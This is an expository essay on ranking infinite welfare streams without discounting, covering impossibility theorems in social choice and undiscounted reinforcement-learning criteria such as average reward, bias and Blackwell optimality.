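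Strong Pareto and full anonymity contradict each other. Take the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and change the first 0 to a 1, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. One generation is better off and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto the new stream is better. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can match the nth 1 in one stream with the nth 1 in the other, and do the same with the 0s. The new stream is therefore a reordering of the old one, and under full anonymity the two are equally good.

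The conflict remains even under weak Pareto, which requires only that a stream count as better when every generation gains. Lauwers takes an example from Fleurbaey and Michel in which generation t starts with a welfare of 1/t if t is odd and 2 − 1/t if t is even.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.83 |
| After | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.83 | 0.33 | 1.88 |

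Generation 1 takes the level that generation 2 had, and each even-numbered generation takes the level of the next even-numbered one. From generation 3 on, each odd-numbered generation takes the level of the previous odd-numbered one. Every generation is then better off, even though the levels are the same as before in a different order.

Full anonymity also implies that a future in which 99 of every 100 generations flourish is exactly as good as one in which 1 of every 100 does. Many people will find that harder to accept than treating different times somewhat unequally.

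Economists therefore usually work with finite anonymity, which allows only finitely many generations to change places. Such a reordering cannot turn 1, 0, 1, 0, … into 1, 1, 1, 0, …, because it leaves all the later generations in place, and the earlier ones would need an extra 1. Under finite anonymity, swapping this generation's welfare with that of a generation 10,000 years from now still makes no difference.

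Intermediate conditions have drawbacks too. Fixed-step anonymity also allows reordering within successive blocks of equal length, so it makes 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … equally good. Lauwers shows that it is compatible with strong Pareto, but not if we add stationarity, which requires that two streams with the same first level keep their ranking when we delete that level. Under fixed-step anonymity, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equally good. Deleting the first 0 from each leaves 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which stationarity then requires to be equally good. But the first is better than 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … by strong Pareto, and the second is only as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … by fixed-step anonymity, so the two cannot be equally good.

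### Diamond's theorem on continuity

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, asked what follows if a ranking is also continuous, meaning that tiny changes to a stream never make its value jump. So if a sequence of streams approaches z, and every stream in the sequence is exactly as good as x, then z is exactly as good as x. This requirement depends on how we measure closeness, and Diamond considered two measures.

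In the product topology, two welfare streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial stretch, whatever happens later. Consider a sequence of streams in which the first gives one unit of welfare to generation 1 alone, the second gives one unit to generation 2 alone, and so on. Under finite anonymity, all these streams are equally good. They also converge to the all-zero stream, because each begins with more 0s than the last. By continuity, a unit for generation 1 is then no better than nothing, which contradicts strong Pareto. But this measure of closeness already gives more weight to the near future, so the result is not very surprising.

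The other way is to take the largest difference in any single period, which gives early and late periods the same importance. In the theorem as Lauwers states it, welfare levels lie between 0 and 1, and no complete and transitive ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity when distance is measured this way. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams, and a transitive one puts x above z whenever it puts x above y and y above z.

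The conflict appears in a stream where the first generation has level 0 and the levels of the others run through every fraction from 0 to 1 in some order. Raising the first generation from 0 to 1 is an improvement by strong Pareto. Suppose the original stream is reordered instead, so that the first generation gets 1, the generation that had 1 gets 0.99, the one that had 0.99 gets 0.98, and so on down to the generation that had 0.01, which gets the first generation's 0. The result matches the improved stream except that 100 generations each have 0.01 less.

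With steps of 0.001, a thousand generations have 0.001 less. Each of these reorderings moves finitely many generations, so each is as good as the original stream, and they can be made as close as we like to the improved stream. By continuity, the improved stream is then only as good as the original, which contradicts strong Pareto.

The example also suggests a reason to reject continuity. A thousand losses of 0.001 add up to 1, but the distance between the streams is only 0.001. Lauwers describes continuity as a technical condition rather than an ethical one, and notes that every ranking is continuous under another definition of distance.

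### Basu and Mitra's theorem on numerical scores

Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity*, dropped the continuity requirement but still required a social welfare function, which gives each stream a real number, higher for better streams, as a discounted sum does. They proved that no such function satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even when only two welfare levels are possible.

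The proof constructs more gaps between scores than the real numbers have room for. Each generation gets a different fraction between 0 and 1, with every fraction used. For any real number r between 0 and 1, define a stream that gives 1 to the generations whose fraction is below r and 0 to the rest. Changing one of the 0s to a 1 gives a stream with a higher score, by strong Pareto, so there is a gap between the two scores.

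For a larger number s, the stream has infinitely many more 1s, because infinitely many fractions lie between r and s. This stream is better even than the improved version for r. If the extra 1 in that version is somewhere the stream for s has a 0, finite anonymity lets us move it to a place where only the stream for s has a 1. So the whole gap for s lies above the gap for r, and no two gaps overlap.

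Every gap contains a fraction, and the gaps don't overlap, so each real number between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible because a list can include every fraction but not every real number between 0 and 1. The argument doesn't apply to discounted sums, because moving the extra 1 to a different time changes the score.

Later authors asked how much they had to weaken the Pareto principle to make a score possible. Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, found that the impossibility remains even if the score may ignore gains to only finitely many generations. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, studied improvements in which nobody loses and all but finitely many generations gain. The table also includes the earlier results they report.

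| A stream must be better if nobody loses and … | Is a score with finite anonymity possible? |
|---|---|
| one generation gains | No |
| infinitely many generations gain | No |
| the share of generations that gain approaches 100% | Only with finitely many welfare levels |
| all but finitely many generations gain | Only if the levels contain no two-way endless ladder |
| every generation gains | Only if the levels contain no two-way endless ladder |

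A two-way endless ladder is a set of levels ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest level. The levels from 0 to 1 contain one (…, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …), but the levels 1, 2, 3, … do not.

For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi construct a score from the number of generations at each level. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 scores better. If two streams tie there, the one with fewer at level 2 scores better, and so on. Once a level occurs infinitely often, the counts at higher levels don't affect the score. The score satisfies even full anonymity, but many improvements leave it unchanged. A future with one generation in 100 at level 1 and the rest at level 2 gets the same score as one with 99 in 100 at level 1.

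### A ranking that nobody can write down

A ranking of streams could order them without giving each one a score, much as a dictionary orders words without giving each one a number. Svensson (1980) proved in *Equity Among Generations* that a complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

Zame (2007) sketches the proof in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* The proof starts with a partial ranking that puts y above x if some finite reordering of y is at least as good as x for every generation and better for one. This ranking respects both conditions, but it leaves many pairs unranked, such as 2, 2, 2, 2, … and 3, 3, 1, 1, …. A lemma that Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that all the missing comparisons can be filled in without contradiction.

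The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they have picked one item from each of infinitely many sets, even without a rule for picking. Svensson's proof therefore shows that a consistent way to fill the gaps exists, but doesn't construct one. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could construct one, and Zame and Lauwers confirmed versions of the conjecture by different methods.

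Zame's argument is simplest for streams of 0s and 1s, with a fair coin tossed for each generation. Suppose that for two such streams there is a definite probability that the second is better. Under finite anonymity, rearranging finitely many tosses never changes which is better, so the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law implies that this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the first stream has the same probability of being better. They cannot both be 1, so both are 0, and the streams tie with probability 1.

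Some fixed stream must then tie with almost every random stream. Reversing the first toss of a random stream leaves it just as random, so the reversed stream also ties with the fixed stream with probability 1. But by strong Pareto, reversing a toss always makes a stream better or worse, so the original and reversed streams cannot both tie with the fixed one. The assumption that "the second is better" has a definite probability must therefore be false, which means the ranking is a non-measurable set.

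Ordinary methods cannot produce such sets. Solovay showed in 1970, assuming that a further axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent, that there is a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the basic Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom of choice that allows an endless series of choices, one after another, and is enough for most of classical analysis. No complete ranking in this model satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto, so nobody can prove from those axioms that such a ranking exists. Zame also proves that even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can write a formula and prove that it defines a complete ranking that meets both conditions.

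In *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, Lauwers (2009, final version 2010) reaches a similar conclusion without using probability. His proof needs only two welfare levels and a Pareto principle that ranks a stream higher when infinitely many generations gain and none lose. He builds two streams from an endless list of dates. In stream A, welfare is 1 from the first date until the second, from the third until the fourth, and so on. In stream B, it is 1 in the intervals between those.

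When the list of dates is 1, 2, 3, …, stream A is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and stream B is 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Suppose B is better and we delete the first date from the list. The new A is the old B, and the new B is the old A with its first 1 changed to 0, so A is now better. Lauwers shows that however a complete ranking judges the two streams, we can change whether B is better by deleting some of the dates.

The ranking would therefore divide endless lists of dates into two classes so that every list contains an endless sublist from each class. Mathematicians call such a division non-Ramsey, and it does not exist in Solovay's model either. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of such an existence proof to news of a treasure without its location, and adds that in this case we also know nobody will ever find the treasure.

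Zame also shows that, for almost all pairs of randomly generated streams, any ranking with finite anonymity, complete or not, puts neither stream strictly above the other. ("Almost all" refers here to outer measure, which gives a size even to sets without a probability.) But random streams closely resemble each other, since each contains about half 1s and half 0s over any long stretch. The result therefore doesn't show that an impartial ranking fails in choices where one future is clearly better, such as 2s for ever against 1s for ever.

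### Which condition to give up

Lauwers concludes in his 2014 survey that a ranking which people can actually describe can have at most two of completeness, anonymity and the Pareto principle. Discounting is one of several ways to choose two:

| Condition dropped | Example of a ranking | A consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Discounted sum | 1, 0, 0, 0, … is better than 0, 1, 0, 0, … |
| Strong Pareto | Lowest level in the stream, with whole-number levels | 1, 0, 1, 0, … ties with 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
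| Completeness | Svensson's starting point, before filling the gaps | 2, 2, 2, 2, … and 3, 3, 1, 1, … are unranked |

Economists have defended each solution. Lauwers prefers to begin with an incomplete ranking because it leaves more options open. *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria* keeps full anonymity and uses a weaker condition than strong Pareto. Its stated reason is that when two futures have different numbers of people in each generation, there is no natural way to pair the people in one with those in the other.

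The theorems show that a complete or numerical ranking cannot be both impartial (anonymity) and sensitive to every improvement (strong Pareto), but they don't justify discounting on their own. Someone who gives up anonymity still needs a reason for dropping that condition rather than another. The theorems also don't determine how much to discount, since a γ of 0.5 and a γ of 0.999 both give complete numerical rankings that satisfy strong Pareto.

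A ranking that can't compare every pair of streams may also be enough for the choices people face. Jonsson uses 2, 2, 2, 2, … and 3, 3, 1, 1, … to represent conserving and depleting a natural resource. The running totals are equal after four generations, and conservation is ahead from the fifth onwards. A rule based on running totals can therefore rank conservation higher without discounting.

Jonsson adds that the two policies would lead to different people being born, so a rule that compares the same individuals in both futures cannot be applied. He proposes comparing whoever is born at a given time in one future with whoever is born at that time in the other.

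All these conflicts also depend on the future being endless. If plans affect welfare for only 500 years, adding up welfare without discounting gives every plan a number by which to rank it. This sum treats every year equally and rises with every improvement, so none of these theorems gives a reason to count the last year less than the first.

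## Can an agent plan for ever without discounting?

The impossibility theorems cover every possible stream of welfare or reward. But when an agent follows a fixed policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, its expected rewards approach either a constant level or a repeating cycle. Researchers can use this regularity to rank endless futures without a discount factor.

### The average reward and what it misses

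The simplest undiscounted criterion is the long-run average reward per step, which researchers call the gain. To find it, add up the expected rewards over the first T steps, divide by T, and let T grow without limit:

gain = limit of (1/T) · E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]

The engineer Ronald Howard studied a plan's gain, its long-run average reward, in 1960 as a way to avoid infinite totals. Two plans that yield rewards of 2 and 1 a year have gains of 2 and 1, so they can be ranked by gain even though both total rewards are infinite.

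But rewards over any finite period don't affect the gain. Suppose plan A loses 1 at each of the first million steps and then earns 1 at every step for ever, while plan B earns 1 at every step from the start. A's average is 0.998 after a billion steps and 0.999998 after a trillion. Both plans have a gain of 1, although A remains two million units behind B after the first million steps.

In economists' terms, the gain satisfies finite anonymity but fails strong Pareto, because an extra reward at one step, or at a million steps, never raises it. Finite reorderings of the rewards never change the gain, but infinite ones can, contrary to Denis's claim that no reordering does. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has a gain of 1/2, and moving its 1s forward to make 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … raises the gain to 2/3.

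This limitation does no harm if the agent keeps returning to every state under every policy, since no state then belongs to a passing phase. It does the most harm in episodic tasks. If we model the end of a game as a final state with a reward of 0 for ever, every policy has a gain of 0, so a win and a loss score the same.

Dewanto and Gallagher get round this by replacing the final state with a reset that takes one step and starts the next episode. In their tests on two episodic tasks, an agent that maximised the average reward with resets performed as well as one that maximised the total reward per episode, and it learned faster. They take this as a sign that the conversion is sound, but it can change the goal. For example, if one policy earns 10 in a four-step episode and another earns 12 in a seven-step episode, their averages, counting the reset, are 2 and 1.5 per step. The average-reward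 agent therefore prefers the policy that earns less per episode.

### Bias as a tie-breaker

To separate plans with the same gain, researchers add up how far each reward lies above or below it:

bias = E[(R₁ − gain) + (R₂ − gain) + (R₃ − gain) + …]

Plan A falls 2 short of its gain at each of the first million steps and matches it afterwards, so its bias is −2,000,000. Plan B always matches its gain and has a bias of 0. (If the rewards follow a repeating cycle, the running sum may oscillate for ever, and its long-run average then serves as the bias.)

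Gain and bias also describe what discounting does when γ is close to 1. Split each reward into two parts, the gain and the difference from the gain. The first part is the same at every step, so its discounted sum is gain/(1−γ). The discounted sum of the differences approaches the bias as γ approaches 1, because every weight approaches 1. Therefore

discounted value = gain/(1−γ) + bias + a remainder that shrinks to 0.

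The mathematician David Blackwell published this expansion in 1962. The table applies it to a shorter version of plan A, with 100 bad steps instead of a million. This version has a gain of 1 and a bias of −200.

| γ | gain/(1−γ) | gain/(1−γ) + bias | Exact discounted value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | −100 | −26.8 | 73.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 800 | 809.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 9,801.0 | 1.0 |

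As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the bias stays the same, so any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias. An agent that ranks plans by gain first and bias second will give up a million units of reward now to raise its average reward by 0.001 per step, even though it needs a billion steps to recover the loss. A discounting agent makes that trade only if its γ is within about a billionth of 1.

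### From gain to Blackwell optimality

Some policies tie on both gain and bias. For instance, one policy earns 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards, and another earns 1 at each of the first two steps and nothing afterwards. Both have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2. Their discounted values are 2 and 1 + γ. The difference, 1 − γ, shrinks to 0 as γ approaches 1 but is positive at every γ below 1.

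In 1969 the operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned this observation into a whole series of criteria. Take a policy, subtract a rival's discounted value from its own, and call the result D(γ). The policy is n-discount optimal if, for every rival and every starting state,

limit of D(γ)/(1−γ)ⁿ ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1.

The series starts at n = −1, where the formula multiplies D by 1−γ. This cancels the denominator in gain/(1−γ) and shrinks the other terms to zero, so only the difference in gain remains. At n = 0 the formula leaves D unchanged. If the gains differ, D grows without limit in favour of the policy with the higher gain, and if they are equal, D approaches the difference in bias. At n = 1 the formula divides D by 1−γ, which magnifies differences that would otherwise vanish. In the example, D is 1−γ, so the division gives 1 and the policy that earns 2 at once ranks higher.

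Each criterion in the series keeps only some of the policies that passed the one before. Veinott proved that a policy passes all of them exactly when it is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it stays optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. In a process with a finite number of states, the criteria eventually stop removing policies. With 100 states, for example, no criterion beyond n = 98 removes any more.

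Blackwell optimality slightly favours earlier rewards. The stream 1, 0, 0, … has a higher discounted value than 0, 1, 0, 0, … at every γ below 1, so a Blackwell optimal agent takes the earlier reward, while an agent that compares only gain and bias is indifferent. This preference only matters when gain and bias are both equal, but anyone who strictly accepts finite anonymity would have to stop at bias (n = 0).

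### Why one policy wins in the end

Blackwell proved that every finite process has a Blackwell optimal policy. The result needs proof because the best policy might otherwise keep changing as γ approaches 1. Pitera and Stettner (2026) sketch the usual argument in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*.

Under a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations, one per state, gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values at a given state is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is zero either for every γ or for only finitely many. As γ rises towards 1, which policy has the higher value at that state can therefore change only finitely many times.

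There are also only finitely many policies that take a fixed action in each state, and so only finitely many pairs of them. Each pair swaps finitely many times, so above some value of γ the ranking never changes. At any given γ, one of these policies is optimal in every state, so a policy that is optimal above that value remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

Both finiteness conditions matter. Modelling the fund that pays more every year takes infinitely many states. The best year to cash it gets later without limit as γ rises towards 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

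The argument can also fail with only a few states if the agent dislikes risk. Pitera and Stettner study agents that do not maximise the average of the discounted sum, S, but

(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θS)],

where a negative θ makes the agent cautious and a positive one makes it seek risk. A gamble far in the future has smaller discounted stakes, and on this formula an agent is closer to neutral about small stakes than about large ones. The same agent in the same state may therefore play safe today and gamble in a thousand steps. Its best policy now depends on the date, and there are infinitely many policies of that kind. Pitera and Stettner report a weaker result in its place. Under suitable conditions, take the rule that the best discounted policy uses at any chosen step, and apply that rule permanently. If γ is close enough to 1, this is optimal for the undiscounted version of the risk-sensitive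 goal.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

Blackwell's theorem suggests an easy way to plan without discounting, which is to solve the discounted problem with γ above the last value at which the optimal policy changes. That threshold is difficult to find. In Denis's example of staying put or walking on, it depends on the length of the walk and on both rewards. Denis proves that a designer who knows all three can calculate a safe γ, but one who knows only two cannot, because for any γ some problem fits the two known facts and needs a higher γ.

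In *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) study how high the threshold can be for a problem with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M. Their results also cover games in which two opponents control different states.

They show how bad things can get with a simple process. In a version with ten states and probabilities in tenths, the agent can stay at home and earn nothing, or pay 1 to try a series of nine doors. Each door opens with probability 1/10, and if one stays shut, the agent goes back home. Behind the last door it earns 1 at every step for ever. An attempt succeeds with probability 10⁻⁹, so it is worth its price only if

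10⁻⁹ · γ⁹/(1−γ) > 1,

which requires a γ within about a billionth of 1. At any lower γ, including 0.999999, the best policy is to stay at home. An undiscounted agent keeps trying. It will need a billion attempts on average, at a cost of a billion units, but it gets through eventually with probability 1, and its gain is then 1 instead of 0.

In general, this construction gives a threshold within 1/[(2W−1)·M^(n−1)] of 1, so each extra state can divide the distance by M. With twenty states and probabilities in tenths, the distance is 10⁻¹⁹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds a γ so close to 1 to exactly 1.

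In the other direction, Allamigeon and colleagues prove that γ is always high enough for Blackwell optimality if

(1−γ)/γ < 1 / [4W · M^(n−1) · C],

where C is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of a fixed size from n+1 objects. For ten states, C is 462. If the rewards are −1, 0 or 1 and the probabilities are in tenths, every γ within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1 is safe. The nine doors show that a guarantee for all such problems cannot start any lower than about 10⁻⁹ from 1. The two figures differ by a factor of less than 2,000, and Allamigeon and colleagues leave it as an open problem to close the gap.

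These are worst cases, and they depend heavily on actions having random outcomes. If every action has a deterministic outcome and the designer only wants the highest gain, the same paper gives a far milder condition. With rewards of −1, 0 or 1, a γ of 0.9985 is enough in every such problem with ten states, and a γ of about 0.9999985 is enough with 100 states.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that trying to avoid this question by setting γ as close to 1 as the computer allows can backfire. When gain/(1−γ) is enormous, rounding errors hide the smaller terms of the expansion, and the computer cannot distinguish policies that differ only in those terms. In practice, γ therefore needs to be above the threshold but not too far above it.

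### Nearly optimal and still wrong

Learning algorithms usually find approximately optimal policies, and Denis argues that these are not good enough near the threshold. He introduces Blackwell regret, which is the value of a Blackwell optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent learned, averaged over the starting states. For both values, the discount factor is the higher of the threshold and the γ used in training. An agent trained with a low γ may have a large Blackwell regret even if its policy is optimal for that γ.

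Staying and walking had nearly equal values close to the threshold. Denis proves that for any tolerance, however small, there is a problem in which a policy within that tolerance of the Blackwell optimal one does not even have the highest gain. He compares this to a daredevil who jumps a canyon and nearly reaches the other side.

Denis tested this on a small process with a minor reward close by and a larger one further off. The learning algorithm, delayed Q-learning, is guaranteed with high probability to produce a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best one.

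| | γ barely above the threshold | γ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Runs | 5 | 5 |
| Average samples before the algorithm stopped | 26 billion | 100 billion |
| Measured gap between the two policies' values | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Runs that learned the Blackwell optimal policy | 0 | 5 |

When γ was just above the threshold, every run produced a policy that collected the minor reward, so none of the policies was even gain optimal. The algorithm still met its guarantee, because the loss was about a hundredth of the tolerance.

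The experiment is weak evidence about how much extra γ an agent needs. It consists of ten runs on one tiny process, in an unreviewed preprint that Denis marks as work in progress. The two settings also differ in tolerance as well as in γ. At γ = 0.85 too, the gap between the policies was far below the tolerance, so the guarantee did not ensure success. The failures still show that a γ above the threshold is not sufficient when the algorithm stops at an approximate solution.

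### What should a discounting agent maximise?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* raises a more basic objection, which concerns agents in large continuing tasks. Such an agent cannot store a separate action for every state, so it uses function approximation, a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that treats similar states alike. The agent can therefore follow only some of the possible policies.

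A policy is usually called optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Such a policy is always available without function approximation, but an agent that uses function approximation may be unable to represent it. The policies it can represent may each be better in different states. Suppose policy X has a value of 10 from state A and 4 from state B, while policy Y has a value of 6 from A and 9 from B. Neither is better in both states, so this definition does not determine which one the agent should learn.

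Giving each state a weight would decide between X and Y. If A and B count equally, Y wins by 7.5 to 7, and if A has 70% of the weight, X wins by 8.2 to 6.9. The paper rejects using the probabilities of starting in each state as the weights, because an agent that runs for ever may never see its starting states again. Arbitrary weights would be an instruction from the designer on top of the rewards.

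The natural choice is the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. With these weights, however, the discount factor drops out. Write d(s) for the share of time in state s, r(s) for the expected reward there, and J for the weighted average of the discounted values v(s). Each value satisfies

v(s) = r(s) + γ · (average value of the next state).

Now average both sides over the states, using the weights d(s). The left side becomes J. The rewards average out to the gain. The average value of the next state is J again, because if the agent's present state follows the long-run shares, so does its next one. So

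J = gain + γJ, which gives J = gain/(1−γ).

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest J also has the highest gain, whatever γ is. This is because each reward counts in full from the step at which it arrives, γ times as much from the step before, γ² times from the step before that, and so on. Every reward in a long run therefore has the same total weight, 1 + γ + γ² + …, whether it comes early or late.

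Even so, ordinary discounting algorithms do not always maximise the gain. In the paper's example, an agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that both routes return to the fork after five steps, with the 2 arriving on the fifth. The gain is then 0.2 for left and 0.4 for right. At γ = 0.5, the discounted value at the fork is 1.03 for always going left and 0.13 for always going right, so an agent that picks the better action there goes left. Averaged over all the states along each route, the discounted values are 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right, in the same proportion as the gains. The agent goes wrong because it makes its only choice at the point where the larger reward is furthest away. It goes right only if 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, which requires γ to be above 0.84.

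Letting γ approach 1 does not solve the problems with discounting, according to the paper. If the designer takes the limit first and then looks for the best policy, the objective is just the gain. If the designer instead solves the problem for higher and higher values of γ, the policies eventually become Blackwell optimal, but many learning algorithms become unstable as γ rises, and nobody knows in advance how high it must be.

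### How far the objection reaches

The paper's title overstates its argument. Average discounted value over the starting states is a valid objective, because it gives every policy a number. Dewanto and Gallagher describe it as the standard objective for discounted policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step to raise its value. The paper's objection is that this is the wrong objective for a task that never ends, but whether that holds depends on why the designer discounts. If γ stands for a constant risk of breakdown, or for a judgement that later rewards matter less, the early states deserve more weight. The objection is therefore strongest when γ is only part of the solution method.

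Average reward can have the same problem as discounted value. The paper assumes that the long-run shares of time do not depend on where the agent starts. If the agent can get stuck in either of two separate regions, a policy's gain depends on which one the agent ends up in. One policy may then have the higher gain from state A and another from state B, so the designer again has to choose how to weight the states. Even when the gain is the same from every state, an agent that maximises only the gain will accept a million bad steps at the start.

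Discounting has practical advantages besides guaranteed convergence. A policy-gradient method estimates from sample runs how a change in the policy would affect later rewards, and rewards far in the future add a lot of noise. A lower γ reduces the noise but introduces a systematic error. Dewanto and Gallagher, who favour the average reward on balance, reply that designers can get a similar effect by shortening the sample runs or subtracting a baseline from the rewards.

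### Learning without a discount factor

An agent can learn gain and bias directly. For a fixed policy, the biases of the states satisfy

bias(s) = r(s) − gain + (average bias of the next state).

This is the discounted equation with γ removed and the gain subtracted from the reward. The subtraction keeps the sum finite, because rewards above and below the average cancel in the long run.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, needs only a small change to work this way. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the ordinary version moves its estimate Q(s,a) towards

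r + γ · (highest Q in s′),

and the average-reward version moves it towards

r − (estimated gain) + (highest Q in s′).

An agent can estimate the gain by using the highest Q-value in a chosen reference state. If every Q-value is 5 units too high, the estimated gain is also 5 units too high, so subtracting it in each update brings the Q-values back down. The constant error therefore fades, whereas an undiscounted update without this subtraction would preserve it for ever.

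Anton Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement learning algorithm for average reward in 1993. Denis wrote in 2019 that no undiscounted method had been proved to converge, but *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, from the same year, cites a 2001 proof for the method with a reference state. The simpler algorithms estimate a single gain for the whole process, so they assume that the agent cannot get stuck in regions with different gains.

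Dewanto and Gallagher see average-reward learning as the first stage of a larger programme. The equation for bias uses the solution for gain, and the equation for each later term of the expansion uses the solution of the one before. An agent that has learned gain and bias could therefore go on to the higher criteria and approach Blackwell optimality without choosing a γ.

Recent theory still often uses discounted problems to study average reward. Pitera and Stettner describe Blackwell optimality as a bridge that lets reinforcement learning extend results from discounted problems to average reward, and they note that understanding it better is on a list of open problems in the field. For the two-player games that Allamigeon and colleagues study, no known algorithm computes Blackwell optimal policies in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power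 of the problem's size.

A designer can use their bounds to solve a discounted game instead, with γ above the threshold, but this takes more work as γ approaches 1. For some methods that learn from samples without knowing the rules of the game, the number of samples needed grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ). At the threshold for the nine doors, that cube alone is 10²⁷.

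## Can endless futures be compared without favouring the near?

Gain and bias rely on rewards that eventually settle down or repeat, but welfare over endless generations may do neither. The impossibility theorems rule out a complete ranking that anyone can describe and that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, but a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked can satisfy both. Economists have proposed many such rankings, and a 2024 survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey covers overtaking criteria, averaging criteria and criteria that use infinite numbers, among others.

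Three pairs of streams show how the methods of comparison differ. The first is (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …). The second is (1, 1, 1, …) and the same stream delayed by one period, (0, 1, 1, 1, …). The third is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The plain sum is infinite for all of these streams, and the long-run average differs only within the first pair.

Strong Pareto requires the delayed stream of 1s to rank lower, even for someone who treats all times equally, because the delay produces the same stream as taking one unit from the first generation and leaving the other 1s where they are. A ranking can therefore put the delayed stream lower without favouring the near.

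### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion, introduced by Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965, and the catching-up criterion, introduced by David Gale in 1967, both compare the running totals of two streams. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) states both rules. Under overtaking, stream u is at least as good as stream v if, from some date on, u's running total never falls below v's. Catching-up also allows u's total to be lower, provided the shortfall approaches zero.

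Overtaking and catching-up give different rankings when the stream 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … is compared with the same stream delayed by one period. The undelayed stream's running total is ahead by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. Overtaking ranks the undelayed stream higher because this lead is always positive. Catching-up ranks the two equally because the lead shrinks to zero. Ordinary addition also ranks them equally, since both streams add up to 1.

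Both rules subtract one stream from the other before adding, so they can distinguish a stream of 1s from a stream of 2s. The order of these operations also matters in game theory. *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon* (2025) finds that new equilibria appear in very long repeated games if players add up their enormous payoffs before comparing them, but not if they use overtaking.

In the first test pair, the lead of the 2s grows by 1 every period. In the second, the undelayed stream is always 1 ahead. In the third, the lead of 1, 0, 1, 0, … alternates between 1 and 0. It never falls below zero, so both criteria rank that stream higher. Ord uses a stricter version of overtaking that requires the lead to stay above zero, which leaves the third pair unranked.

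The other versions also fail if the example changes slightly. If the first generation of the second stream gets 0.3 instead of 0, the streams are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0.3, 1, 0, 1, …. The first stream's cumulative lead then alternates between 0.7 and −0.3 for ever, so neither criterion ranks the pair. The same happens with any other number between 0 and 1. Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects that a criterion with such gaps often leads to no choice at all.

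### Letting the discount fade away

Jonsson and Voorneveld fill many of these gaps by going back to the discounted sum. They take the discounted lead of u over v,

D(γ) = (u₁ − v₁) + γ(u₂ − v₂) + γ²(u₃ − v₃) + …,

and let γ rise towards 1. Stream u is at least as good as v if any shortfall of D(γ) below zero vanishes in the limit. They call the criterion limit-discounted utilitarianism.

For the third pair, D(γ) is 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + …, which equals 1/(1+γ) and approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … is therefore better by half a unit. If the first generation of the other stream gets 0.3, the advantage falls to 0.2, and if it gets 0.5, the streams tie. The running leads 1, 0, 1, 0, … also average half a unit. In general, if the running leads are bounded and have a long-run average, the criterion ranks by that average.

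In the third pair, the second stream is the first delayed by one period, so the delay lowers its value by 1/2. Delaying a stream of 1s lowers its value by 1. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that delaying any stream with a long-run average lowers its value by exactly that average, and they give an argument for this that doesn't mention discounting. Suppose that giving c to the new first generation exactly makes up for delaying the stream a, b, a, b, …. By stationarity, delaying the stream again and giving c to the new first generation again also leaves its value unchanged. The result is c, c, a, b, a, b, …, which differs from the original only in the first two places. The totals there must match, so 2c = a + b, and c is the average of a and b.

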